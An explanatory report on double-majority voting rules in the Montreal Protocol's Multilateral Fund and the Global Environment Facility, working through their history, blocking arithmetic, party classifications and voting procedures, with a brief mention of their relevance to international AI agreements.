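# Double-majority voting in the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and the Global Environment Facility, and its use as a model for AI agreements

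## What is a double majority, and what quarrel was it meant to settle?

A double majority is a voting rule that requires two majorities to pass a decision. Some bodies divide their members into two groups and require a majority in each. Others count the same votes by two measures, such as the number of states and the money those states have paid in. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and the Global Environment Facility adopted rules of this kind between 1990 and 1994 so that neither the states that pay nor the states that receive could pass a decision alone.

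The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol is the older of the two. The Protocol is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members are 197 states and the European Union. The Fund reports that it pays developing countries to phase out those chemicals and to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of strong greenhouse gases, and that a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries oversees the work.

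The other is the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which gives developing countries money to meet the aims of six environmental conventions, including those on climate change, biodiversity and mercury. According to its *Organization* page, the GEF has 186 member countries, which share 32 seats on its Council.

### Votes by money or votes by country

Both rules came out of a dispute over who should control money that rich states give and poor states spend. Each side could point to an existing voting system. In the United Nations General Assembly, every state has one vote. Treaties usually do the same, and *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) notes this practice in agreements that states concluded or were negotiating that year. The World Bank gives each member a small fixed number of votes plus one for every share of stock it holds, and shareholdings reflect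 economic strength. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit, 2004), a paper for the German development ministry, put the combined share of the 30 OECD members, most of them rich countries, at 62.7 percent of the Bank's votes. It describes the Bank's model as "one dollar – one vote" and the General Assembly's as "one country – one vote".

Around 1990, developed countries wanted environmental funds that resembled the World Bank, while developing countries wanted something closer to a UN body. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg 1999), a history published by the GEF itself, acknowledges that this is a simplification. Everyone in the GEF talks saw from the start that neither model would work in its pure form, and they argued about how much of each to adopt. Developing countries had long defended the principle of one country, one vote. When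 they failed to get it in a new agricultural fund in 1976, they declared that they would "continue to fight" for it everywhere, according to *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora 1980). By August 1993 their position on the GEF was more modest. *The Global Environment* (ODI 1993), a briefing by a British development institute, reported that they generally favoured a double majority copied from the Multilateral Fund.

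Donors feared that recipients, who outnumber them, would be able to decide how to spend donors' money if every country had an equal vote. Developed countries wanted more say over their own contributions, and Sjoberg reads their insistence on efficient management partly as a defence against losing control. In 1966 developing countries had used their majority in the General Assembly to set up a UN Capital Development Fund that they would control. Zamora attributes its failure partly to developed countries' dislike of the voting structure, which led them to withhold their money. Recipients could also learn from this, since they were left controlling a fund with very little money.

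Recipients also had reasons to distrust votes weighted by contribution. ODI reported that some of them regarded the World Bank, which had led the GEF since its launch as a pilot scheme, as heavy-handed and biased towards industrialised countries. Many also worried that a fund devoted to climate change and biodiversity might draw aid away from drinking water, sanitation and the spread of deserts, which mattered more to them at home. If votes depended on contributions, donors could outvote them every time they raised such objections. The Institute for Policy Studies, a research group in Washington, described many Southern governments as ambivalent about the GEF, which they had played no role in creating, but ready to accept whatever money it offered.

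But each side needed the other. Greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released, and much of the world's biodiversity lies in developing countries, so rich states could not solve these problems among themselves. The developing countries knew this and, as Jakobeit observes, felt they had more bargaining power than in the negotiations over their debts. Their governments had tight budgets and little reason to spend money on benefits that would spread across the globe and arrive decades later, least of all on climate change, for which they held the industrialised world largely responsible. They therefore made their cooperation conditional on new money. Talks on the GEF still broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in December 1993, as Down To Earth's *The global environmental fiasco* reported, and states did not reach agreement until the following March.

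The new money was to cover what negotiators called the incremental cost, the extra cost of a cleaner option over the one a country would otherwise choose. ODI's examples are substitutes for ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons, which people generally assumed cost more than the originals, and efficient power plants, which usually cost more to build. If an ordinary plant costs $100 million and a cleaner one $120 million, the incremental cost is $20 million. A country that gains only $8 million from the cleaner plant, for instance in saved fuel, will not build it without aid, even if the rest of the world would gain $50 million. A GEF working paper quoted by ODI describes this as the kind of project the fund should finance, because it costs the country more than the country gains but benefits the world by more than it costs.

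The sum is open to dispute. A donor may argue that the fuel savings reduce the bill to $12 million, and the recipient may answer that its real alternative was a cheaper plant costing $90 million, which would raise the bill to $30 million. Jakobeit reports that critics of the early GEF called the whole policy a new form of conditionality. Somebody has to settle such questions, in general guidelines or project by project, so countries had reason to argue over the voting rule.

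### The terms

Most international bodies try to avoid voting. They decide by consensus, adopting a decision without a vote if no member formally objects. Consensus resembles unanimity, but Zamora points out that a single dissenter can force a vote, which is then decided under the formal rule. *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in the use of consensus. Both environmental funds also seek consensus first and vote by double majority only if consensus fails.

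Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes according to some measure, such as their financial contributions. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, such as 60 percent or two-thirds. Every threshold also creates a blocking minority, the smallest set of votes that can stop a decision. For example, changes to the World Bank's founding articles need 85 percent of the voting power and three-fifths of the members, so any member with more than 15 percent of the voting power can block a change. The United States held 16.40 percent when Jakobeit wrote, so it could do this alone.

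A rule of concurrent majorities sorts a body's members into blocs and requires a separate majority in each. In 2011, the International Coffee Organization prepared to choose an executive director under such a rule. If its council could not reach consensus, the appointment would need at least 70 percent of the exporting members present and voting, and at least 70 percent of the importing ones. The Multilateral Fund's double majority is a rule of this kind, with developed and developing countries as the two blocs. The GEF instead counts the same votes twice, once by states and once by contributions, without dividing its members into blocs.

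### One fund, ten members, four ways of counting

A hypothetical fund with three donors and seven recipients shows how the choice of voting rule affects decisions. Donor A pays $60 million of the $100 million total, donor B pays $25 million and donor C pays $15 million. The recipients pay nothing. A majority means more than half.

The recipients propose that the fund pay the full price of every cleaner power plant, rather than only the extra cost. All seven recipients vote yes and all three donors vote no. The proposal passes by seven to three if each state has one vote, but fails by 100 to zero if votes are weighted by contribution. It also fails under a double majority, because no donor supports it.

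The donors then propose that recipients must buy all their equipment from firms in donor countries. Now the donors vote in favor and the recipients vote against. The proposal fails if each state has one vote, but passes if votes are weighted by contribution. Under a double majority it again fails, this time because too few recipients support it.

Finally, somebody drafts a compromise in which the fund pays for the extra cost and for training engineers. Donors B and C and five recipients accept it, but Donor A and two recipients do not.

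| Proposal | Votes in favour | One state, one vote | Votes by contribution | Double majority in two groups | Double majority by two measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price of every plant | 7 recipients | Passes, 7 to 3 | Fails, 0 to 100 | Fails: 0 of 3 donors | Fails: 7 of 10 states, none of the money |
| Equipment from donors' firms | 3 donors | Fails, 3 to 7 | Passes, 100 to 0 | Fails: 0 of 7 recipients | Fails: all of the money, 3 of 10 states |
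| Extra cost plus training | B, C and 5 recipients | Passes, 7 to 3 | Fails, 40 to 60 | Passes: 2 of 3 donors, 5 of 7 recipients | Fails: 7 of 10 states, 40 of 100 million |

Under either kind of double majority, whichever group would rather have no decision wins on the two one-sided proposals. Each group can veto a proposal if it stays together, but neither can pass one by itself. That pushes both towards proposals like the compromise.

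The two kinds of double majority also give different results for the compromise. In a count by groups, it takes two donors or four recipients to stop a decision, so the other two donors, B and C, can outvote A. In a count by money, A's $60 million is enough to block the compromise alone. A double majority by two measures can thus give a single payer a veto if its share is big enough.

A supermajority of states would not have given the donors the same protection. A two-thirds rule in this fund requires seven votes, so the seven recipients could pass a proposal without any donor. A three-quarters rule requires eight, so the three donors could block a proposal, but so could any other three members, including three recipients in a dispute with a neighbour. The donors would also lose this protection as the fund grew. If 20 more recipients joined, the three donors could block a proposal only if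 passing it required more than 90 percent of the votes. Donors had reason to think about growth, because the number of states in the GEF quadrupled between the pilot and the 1994 agreement, according to Sjoberg, and developing countries became the majority.

### Harder to decide, harder to exploit

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes the trade-off behind this example in terms of two costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to get enough members to agree, and the useful decisions that never pass. Exploitation costs are the harms a majority imposes on the members it outvotes. The paper's core argument is that requiring a larger supermajority raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with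 their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note from a series on whether governments should build advanced AI together, quotes this argument.

A double majority in two groups falls between a simple majority and unanimity. With a simple majority of states, the invented fund decides easily, but the donors can lose every vote. Unanimity ensures that no state is outvoted, but the compromise fails because three of the ten members dislike it. Requiring a majority in each group makes decisions harder to pass than a simple majority does, but it protects each group from the other without letting one state block everyone else.

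Some evidence suggests that states worry about being outvoted. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that clauses allowing members to leave were more common where decisions were made by majority or weighted vote than where they required unanimity. They interpret these clauses as insurance for weaker states. The finding is a correlation, but it is consistent with governments considering the risk of being exploited by a majority when they decide whether to join. Posner and Sykes predict, in a passage quoted by Forethought, that organisations made up only of rich states will have weaker voting rules than those that mix rich and poor. The two funds with double majorities fit that prediction, but two cases are too few to test it well.

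A double majority protects groups, so a state that disagrees with its own group gets little from it. Donor A pays more than half of the invented fund's budget but still loses the vote on the compromise when votes are counted by group. The two recipients who voted no also lose. Deadlock is also harder on recipients, who wait for money while donors keep theirs for longer, so recipients can be in more of a hurry to settle even though both groups have the same veto.

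Posner and Sykes find every major voting system in use unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this mainly to the unsolved problem of designing rules that allow efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests, and less to the behaviour of great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which a member can buy extra votes on matters it cares about, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. They concede it may be too new or unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

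## How does the rule work in the Montreal Protocol and its Multilateral Fund?

The Montreal Protocol's members, called Parties, fall into two groups. Article 5 Parties are developing countries that have later deadlines under Article 5 of the treaty for giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, and they may receive money from the Multilateral Fund. The others, mostly industrialised countries, are non-Article 5 Parties and pay into the fund.

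The same double majority applies at two levels. The Meeting of the Parties, which all members attend once a year, decides the fund's overall policies, its budget and each contributor's share. It agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. A smaller Executive Committee then decides how to spend the money.

### The Executive Committee

Each group holds seven of the Committee's 14 seats and chooses the states that fill them. The Meeting of the Parties formally endorses both lists, and members serve for one calendar year. The groups take turns each year picking the chair from their own seven members, and the other group picks the vice-chair. These arrangements appear in the *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive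 Committee* require the fund's staff to agree the provisional agenda with both the chair and the vice-chair, so each group has a say in what the Committee discusses.

The Committee writes the criteria for projects and divides the money among the agencies that carry them out, such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme. It approves national phase-out programmes and every project with an agreed incremental cost above $500,000. It also reviews decisions on smaller projects when the recipient disagrees with them.

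If consensus fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the non-Article 5 members. The arithmetic below therefore describes a fallback that the Protocol's Parties have been reluctant to use. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reported their relief at avoiding an "unprecedented vote" over a seat on another committee.

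### Ten votes out of fourteen

Two-thirds of 14 is nine and a third, so a decision needs ten votes when every member votes. A group that votes together has seven votes, so even without the group condition it would need at least three more from the other group. The condition raises that to four, the smallest majority of seven.

The group condition changes the result only when exactly ten members vote yes and they split 7–3 between the groups. With 11 or more votes in favour, at least four come from each group, which is a majority of its seven members. A total of 1,471 combinations of members reach two-thirds: 1,001 with ten members, 364 with 11, 91 with 12, 14 with 13 and one with all 14. There are 35 ways to choose three members out of seven, and either group can supply the three, so 70 combinations split 7–3. The group condition rules out these 70, or just under 5 percent of the total.

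That percentage would measure the condition's importance only if members voted at random. In a dispute between donors and recipients, members of the same group are likely to vote alike, so a 7–3 split is much more likely than it would be if they voted at random.

Any five members can block a decision, because that leaves only nine of the ten votes needed. Four members can block it only if they all belong to the same group. If three donors and one recipient vote no, for example, the other four donors and six recipients still provide ten votes and a majority in each group.

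According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19*, the Committee's Article 5 members for 2026 are Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico. The non-Article 5 members are Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States. Suppose that Australia, Japan and the United States oppose a new funding guideline and everyone else supports it. The guideline passes by 11 votes to three, because the three European members and Kazakhstan form a majority of the non-Article 5 group. If Kazakhstan changes sides, the guideline fails, even though ten of the 14 members still support it.

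### When members abstain or stay away

The group condition matters more when some members do not vote. The Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, which also apply to the Committee on matters its own rules don't cover, define "present and voting" as being in the room and voting yes or no. Abstaining members, like absent ones, are not counted, so fewer votes are needed for two-thirds.

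Suppose that four non-Article 5 members abstain, leaving seven recipients and three donors. A two-thirds majority of these ten takes seven votes, which the recipients have on their own. They could then loosen the criteria for projects against the votes of all three remaining donors if the group condition didn't also require them to win the support of two of those donors.

In this smaller vote, 176 combinations of votes reach two-thirds. The group condition rules out 25 of them, or about 14 percent, because they lack a majority of the voting donors. If four recipients abstained instead, the condition would protect the recipients by ruling out the same number of combinations.

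Abstaining is therefore a weaker way to oppose a decision than voting no. Four donors can block any decision by voting no, but if they abstain, two of the other three can pass it together with the recipients. If all seven donors abstained, there would be no donor votes to form a majority, and the rules don't cover this case. The natural reading is that the decision would fail, but voting no would make that certain. If all seven stayed away, the committee would lack a quorum, because the general rules require a majority of its members, which is eight of the 14.

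In the Committee's voting rule, the words "present and voting" appear after the reference to the non-Article 5 group but not after the reference to the Article 5 group. Read strictly, the rule would always require the votes of four of the seven Article 5 members, however many were absent, but only a majority of the non-Article 5 members present and voting. This looks like loose drafting, because the equivalent provision in the treaty applies the words to both groups.

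### The full Meeting of the Parties

That provision, Article 10(9), covers the full membership's decisions about the fund. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 10*, the full membership decides the largest questions, including the budget and the percentage that each contributor pays. The procedure is the same as in the Committee, but here the two groups differ greatly in size.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Classification of Parties* lists 147 Article 5 Parties and 51 non-Article 5 Parties, 198 in all. The European Union is one of the 51 but has no additional vote. On matters within its competence, it may cast its member states' 27 votes, but only if they do not vote themselves. The maximum is therefore 197 votes, 147 from Article 5 Parties and 50 from non-Article 5 Parties.

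At full turnout, a two-thirds majority of the 197 Parties is 132 votes. The 147 Article 5 Parties could supply those votes alone. They could also meet without the donors, since the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules applicable to the election of the officers* put the quorum at 132 Parties. Under a plain two-thirds rule, these recipients could set the budget and each donor's contribution. An early working-group draft of the fund's terms, in the Ozone Secretariat's records, would have let Parties adopt the budget by two-thirds if consensus failed. Article 10(9) prevents recipients from deciding alone by also requiring at least 26 of the 50 donor votes.

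| At full turnout | Executive Committee | Meeting of the Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 votes | 7 | 147 |
| Non-Article 5 votes | 7 | 50 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 10 | 132 |
| Majority of the Article 5 group | 4 | 74 |
| Majority of the non-Article 5 group | 4 | 26 |
| Article 5 votes that can block | 4 | 66 |
| Non-Article 5 votes that can block | 4 | 25 |

In the Committee, the group condition protects both sides equally. In the full Meeting at full turnout, it protects only the donors. Recipients do not need it, because a proposal without majority support among them can get at most 73 of their votes and 50 from the donors, for a total of 123, nine short of two-thirds. Without the condition, the donors could not block a proposal on their own, because that takes 66 votes and they have only 50.

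The rule gives no single state a veto, but a bloc that votes together can have one in the full Meeting of the Parties. The European Union's member states hold 27 of the 50 votes in the donor group, so together they can block any decision under Article 10, even if every other Party supports it. They can also supply the donor majority for a decision that the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom all oppose, if at least 105 Article 5 Parties vote for it.

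Under the Parties' general rules of procedure, matters of substance need a two-thirds majority unless the treaty provides otherwise. The treaty requires a double majority only for decisions about the fund, changes to the timetable of cuts, and some decisions about developing countries that cannot comply. *The London Amendment (1990)* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) allows an Article 5 Party to give notice that it cannot meet its obligations because it has received too little money or technology. Other Parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it before the next Meeting. If that Meeting cannot reach consensus on extending the protection, an extension needs a majority of the donors and a majority of the recipients.

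### Changing the timetable of cuts

The rule has its strongest legal effect on the timetable for phasing out chemicals. The Protocol sets how much Parties must reduce their production and consumption of each chemical and by when, and Article 2(9) allows them to change these amounts and dates by a decision called an adjustment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 2*, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The Parties must first try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, under the same double majority that governs the fund. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every Party of the decision. Unless the decision sets another date, it takes effect six months after this notice and binds all Parties, including any that voted against it.

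This is unusual, because a new treaty obligation normally binds only the states that ratify it. The Protocol follows that practice for new chemicals, which must be added by amendment under a procedure in the Vienna Convention, the 1985 ozone treaty to which the Protocol belongs. The Parties used that procedure in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, as the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) records. By allAfrica's count, 176 of the 198 Parties have ratified that amendment. A state can avoid controls on a new chemical by not ratifying them, but it cannot opt out when other Parties tighten controls that already bind it.

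An adjustment may also apply to only one of the groups. The Ozone Secretariat's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* lists a 2018 adjustment for a family of ozone-depleting refrigerants that applied only to non-Article 5 Parties. Without separate majorities, the 147 Article 5 Parties could shorten the donors' deadlines and leave their own unchanged. To shorten the Article 5 Parties' deadlines, all 50 donors would still need 82 Article 5 votes to reach the required 132, but the result would then bind the 65 Article 5 Parties that had voted no.

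The original treaty protected the largest users of the chemicals instead of two fixed groups. In the Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 2*, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the Parties present and voting, representing at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The main chlorofluorocarbons were due to be cut to half of their 1986 level from mid-1998, and Parties could cancel this cut only if those in favour represented two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the consumption.

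The 1987 rule also required a double majority, but it used two measures, the number of states and their consumption, much as the GEF's rule later used two measures. A few heavy users could block a cut no matter how many other states wanted it. In 1990, the London Amendment replaced the consumption test for adjustments with the two group majorities. The Parties adopted the first adjustments at the same meeting, so the 1987 rule was still in force. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

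If the consumption test had stayed, it would have shifted power from non-Article 5 Parties to Article 5 Parties over time. The London Amendment required non-Article 5 Parties to stop using carbon tetrachloride and several chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, while Article 5 Parties could delay for ten years. Between those dates, developing countries would have accounted for most of the permitted consumption of these chemicals, so donors would have lost voting power by meeting their targets. Group majorities avoid this because a Party's vote counts the same however much it consumes.

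### How a state joins a group, and how it leaves

Under this rule, a state's group determines which majority its vote counts towards. To have Article 5 status under Article 5(1), as the London Amendment rewrote it, a state must be a developing country and must have consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the chemicals in Annex A, the main chlorofluorocarbons and halons. It had to meet this limit when the Protocol took effect for it, or at some time between then and 1 January 1999. For a country of ten million people, the limit is 3,000 tonnes a year.

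The Parties to the treaty listed developing countries by name at their first meeting, rather than defining them by income, and have since added countries on request. Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) reproduces the original list. When the Parties accepted Moldova in 1997, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/26* cited its classification by the World Bank and the OECD and its status as a net recipient of UN development aid. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/2*, the Parties accepted Armenia because of its difficult economic situation and low consumption, among other reasons, but would not give it money from the fund until it ratified the London Amendment.

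A country that grows rich does not automatically leave the Article 5 group. China, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Qatar are still Article 5 Parties. Malta left at its own request. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/40* approved the move and noted that Malta would take on the obligations of the other group. Under the fund's terms, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, a state that leaves the Article 5 group partway through a funding period owes a contribution only for the time that remains.

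A country could also lose its Article 5 status for not reporting data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5* let developing countries without complete figures hold the status temporarily for two years, with up to two more if they had asked for help. Those that then failed to report their base-year consumption within a year of their national programme's approval would lose it, unless the Parties decided otherwise. The fund would keep paying for projects it had already approved but approve no new ones.

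The same decision covered developing countries that were first classified as non-Article 5 and later moved into the Article 5 group. They would not be asked to contribute to the fund, but the Parties urged them not to request money for national programmes unless they had been misclassified because of missing data. A state can therefore vote with the recipients without being expected to draw much from the fund.

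"Donors" and "recipients" are therefore only rough names for the two groups. On the 2026 Committee, Kuwait sits with the Article 5 members and Kazakhstan with the non-Article 5 members, although Kuwait is richer per person. Kazakhstan's vote counts towards the donors' majority even if its interests on a question are closer to Brazil's or India's.

Some classifications remain unsettled. The Ozone Secretariat's list shows the State of Palestine in square brackets in the non-Article 5 group, and Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change has called for Palestine to be included under Article 5, with access to the fund. There would then be 148 Article 5 votes and 49 others. A decision would still need 132 votes in total, and the majority needed among donors would fall from 26 to 25.

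The group condition does not appear to cover these classifications. They are not decisions about the fund under Article 10 or the timetable under Article 2, and the London Amendment extends the double majority only to specific paragraphs of Article 5 that deal with supply and compliance. If consensus failed, the general two-thirds rule would apply, and the Article 5 Parties can meet it without donor votes. In principle, they could accept a new country into their group over the objections of every donor. This would add another claim on the fund, but the donors could still refuse to enlarge its budget.

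## How does the rule work in the Global Environment Facility?

The GEF makes decisions by what it calls a double weighted majority. A decision passes only if it has the support of 60 percent of all member states (called Participants) and the states supporting it account for 60 percent of total contributions. The GEF does not sort states into donors and recipients when it votes, so a dispute over which group a state belongs to cannot change the result.

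The rule comes from the GEF's founding agreement, the Instrument, accepted by states in Geneva in March 1994. The voting text in *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) matches that of an earlier edition, *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*. The *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024) repeat this text and add the procedure for holding a vote. None of the 18 decisions in the *Joint Summary of the GEF Council Co-Chairs* (2026), from the Council meeting that ended on 3 June, amended the Instrument or the rules.

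The double weighted majority applies only in the Council, which approves projects, sets operating policies and appoints the GEF's chief executive. The Assembly, where all Participants meet every four years, decides by consensus and cannot vote if consensus fails. It alone can approve amendments to the Instrument, and only on the Council's recommendation, so a single state can stop any change to the voting rule by objecting in the Assembly. The World Bank and two UN agencies must then adopt any amendment the Assembly approves.

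### Thirty-two members cast 186 votes

The Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member represents a constituency of one or more states. The Instrument gives Africa six of the developing-country seats, Asia and the Pacific six, and Latin America and the Caribbean four.

The GEF classifies its two eastern seats differently for different purposes. The Instrument counts them among 18 recipient constituencies and describes the other 14 as mainly non-recipient. Each year the Council also elects one of its members to chair meetings jointly with the chief executive, and the post alternates between recipients and non-recipients. For this election, the rules group the two eastern members with the non-recipients, which splits the Council 16 to 16.

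Constituencies differ greatly in how many states they contain. *GEF Council Members, Alternates and Constituencies* (GEF, 2021) lists France as a constituency of its own. In the GEF's list for June 2024, a member from Mexico represented eight states, including Costa Rica, Panama and Venezuela, and a member from Jordan represented seven.

In a formal vote, a Council member casts one vote for each state in the constituency. In the count by money, each vote is weighted by that state's own past contributions. The member from Mexico can therefore cast five votes for a proposal and three against. The Instrument allows members to split their votes but does not require it. The chairs must record how each member voted on behalf of each state, so a government can check how its vote was cast.

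Seats do matter for the quorum and for project reviews. The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, which is 22 of the 32, so 11 members can prevent a meeting by staying away. Four members can also demand that the Council review a project they believe breaks the Instrument or GEF policy. The chief executive may then endorse the project only if the Council finds that it complies. If the members cannot agree, the project's supporters need a double weighted majority to pass that finding.

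The same principles apply inside a constituency when its states choose their Council member, unless they have agreed on another method. If consensus failed in the eight-state constituency, a candidate would need the support of five states that together provided 60 percent of the group's contributions. Mexico is the only one of the eight listed in the Instrument as a donor to the GEF's first funding round, so on those figures it could block any candidate. The rules include no method for applying the contribution requirement in a constituency where no state has contributed.

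### Counting the states

Sixty percent of the 186 Participants is 111.6, so a decision needs the votes of 112. Any 75 can block it, because that leaves only 111.

This does not by itself guarantee that most recipients agree. The GEF's *The GEF at a Glance* (2024) gives a figure of 149 countries alongside the 186 Participants. If those 149 are the recipients, there are 37 non-recipients, and a proposal that all 37 support still needs 75 recipients, the smallest possible majority of 149.

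One more non-recipient would remove that guarantee. With 38 non-recipients, a proposal backed by all of them would need 74 of 148 recipients, which is exactly half. With 40, it would need only 72 of 146 and could pass even if the other 74 recipients voted against it. Recipients' protection as a group therefore depends on how many states are on each side, which can change. Except where the environmental conventions set the criteria for their own grants, a country qualifies for GEF money if it can receive World Bank finance or certain UN development aid. Countries that grow rich enough to lose both would move the number of non-recipients towards 38.

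The non-recipients' protection comes from the count by contributions. They have no comparable protection in the count by states, because if there are 37 of them, they have only half the number needed to block a decision.

### Counting the money

The World Bank's *GEF Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) puts pledges to the fund at 17,410 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $24.9 billion, by the end of September 2025. Donors would need to account for just under $10 billion of that total to block a decision. The base for an actual vote would differ slightly, because the Instrument counts contributions made, not pledged, and includes some joint financing from the GEF's pilot phase that the Bank's figure leaves out. The $2.4 billion that the fund has earned on its investments does not count toward any donor's vote.

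In the first funding round, which began in 1994, a small number of donors could have blocked a decision. The states named in the Instrument promised a total of SDR 1,394 million.

| Contributor, first round | SDR millions | Share of the named total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 306.92 | 22.0% |
| Japan | 295.95 | 21.2% |
| Germany | 171.30 | 12.3% |
| France | 102.26 | 7.3% |
| United Kingdom | 96.04 | 6.9% |
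| Italy | 81.86 | 5.9% |
| 13 other non-recipients | 305.97 | 21.9% |
| Eight recipients that also contributed | 34.00 | 2.4% |

On these shares, no donor could block a decision alone. The United States and Japan could block one together, because the other donors held only 56.8 percent, but no other pair could. Without Japan, the United States would have needed two partners, such as Germany and France, for a combined 41.6 percent. The 11 contributors that are now members of the European Union held 37.4 percent and would have needed an outside partner, such as the United Kingdom. By contrast, the EU's members can block a decision about the Multilateral Fund by themselves under the Montreal Protocol.

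A few large donors could also meet the contribution requirement on their own. The United States, Japan, Germany and France together held 62.9 percent of total contributions. On those shares and with today's membership, the four could pass a decision with the support of 108 recipients even if every other non-recipient voted against it. The Multilateral Fund's rule would not allow this, because it requires a majority of the donor states that vote. The GEF's rule protects donors according to how much they contribute, so it gives small donors little protection.

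Donors based these GEF shares on the percentages they had agreed in December 1992 for the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. They then scaled up most of the percentages to fill a gap, and some donors added more. Donors therefore started with much the same ranking in the count by money as in that fund.

The first round is now only about 8 percent of everything pledged, which is too small a share to determine which donors could block a decision today. Based on that round, though, it seems unlikely that one donor could do so alone. To hold more than 40 percent of the SDR 17,410 million, the United States would have had to supply about 42 percent of everything pledged outside the first round, almost twice its share in that round.

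### Donors that stop paying

Voting weight depends on a state's total contributions since the pilot phase, so a donor that stops contributing keeps the weight from its past contributions. The GEF's *Participants* page lists 40 countries that have contributed since the beginning. Only 29 of them gave to the 2022–2026 round, according to the GEF's *At a Glance* leaflet (2026). The other 11 would still have some weight in the count by money.

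That weight shrinks slowly as others pay in. Donors initially pledged $3.9 billion for the next round, according to IISD's *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism*. If a donor that had supplied 20 percent of the $24.9 billion so far paid nothing more, its share would fall to 17.3 percent once the others had paid their $3.9 billion. After three four-year rounds of that size, its share would be 13.6 percent.

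For the same reason, new donors gain influence slowly. A first-time donor that paid a tenth of the $3.9 billion would hold only 1.4 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent if votes depended on the current round alone.

Unpaid pledges have little effect on voting weight. The GEF's *Financial Considerations for the GEF-9 Replenishment* (2025) lists $239.8 million in arrears. The United States owed $238.2 million of this: $88.0 million from the 1998–2002 round and $150.2 million from the 2022–2026 round. Since the Instrument counts contributions actually made, donors presumably get no votes for this money until they pay it. But the US arrears equal only about 1 percent of all pledges, so withholding them lowers the country's voting weight by about one percentage point.

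A donor's withdrawal from the GEF could make decisions harder for the remaining states. Any Participant may withdraw, and the number of states needed would then fall from 112 to 111. The Instrument does not state whether the departing state's contributions still count toward the total. On a literal reading they do, because the state did make them. On that reading, if a donor responsible for 20 percent of total contributions left, the remaining states would account for 80 percent and would still need 60 percent, or three-quarters of their combined contributions.

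### An abstention works like a no

Both thresholds are shares of the full totals, including states that do not vote and their contributions. A state that abstains or stays away therefore has the same effect as one that votes no. If 110 Participants vote yes, 20 vote no and 56 abstain, the proposal has 85 percent of the votes cast but fails because it is two votes short of the 112 it needs. A two-thirds rule that ignored abstentions, like the one in the Multilateral Fund, would require only 87 of the 130 votes cast.

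Donors can block a proposal by abstaining. If donors with 45 percent of contributions abstain, the proposal can get no more than 55 percent, which is too little to pass. In the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, by contrast, four donors lose their veto if they abstain.

States can also lose their votes unintentionally. A member who cannot attend may send the constituency's alternate or, if neither is free, appoint a temporary alternate. But a seat can fall vacant when the member and the alternate are both unavailable and the constituency cannot agree on successors. If that happened in the eight-state constituency, supporters of a proposal would have to get the required 112 votes from the other 178 states. Elected chairs may not vote during their year in the post, to keep them neutral, but their alternates vote instead, so their constituencies keep their votes.

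### Calling a vote

Any Council member may require a formal vote on a matter of substance if the Council has made "all practicable efforts" to reach consensus and agreement still appears unattainable. Neither the Instrument nor the rules define a practicable effort. The chair decides whether there is a consensus, and so has some influence over how long discussions continue. The Council adopts and amends its own rules only by consensus, so a majority cannot vote to speed up the procedure.

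When a member demands a vote, all members must receive the motion in writing, and the Council can vote on it only at its next meeting. This gives members time to consult the governments they represent, but it also lets opponents delay a motion even if they are too few to block it.

How long a motion waits depends on when the Council next meets. The Council normally holds regular meetings in June and December, but it scheduled the first one after June 2026 for the week of 25 January 2027. A motion distributed in June would have had to wait almost eight months for that meeting. The Council can also vote at a special meeting, which the chief executive and the elected chair can call with four weeks' notice after consulting the members. It planned an online meeting for 30 and 31 July 2026 to choose a new chief executive, so in principle it could have voted on a June motion then, if it was on the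 agenda.

The chief executive may send an urgent proposal to all members between meetings, giving them at least two weeks to reply. It passes if nobody objects, although a proposal that involves money also needs replies from two-thirds of the members. If any member objects, the proposal goes on the agenda of the next meeting, where the Council can vote on it without waiting for another meeting.

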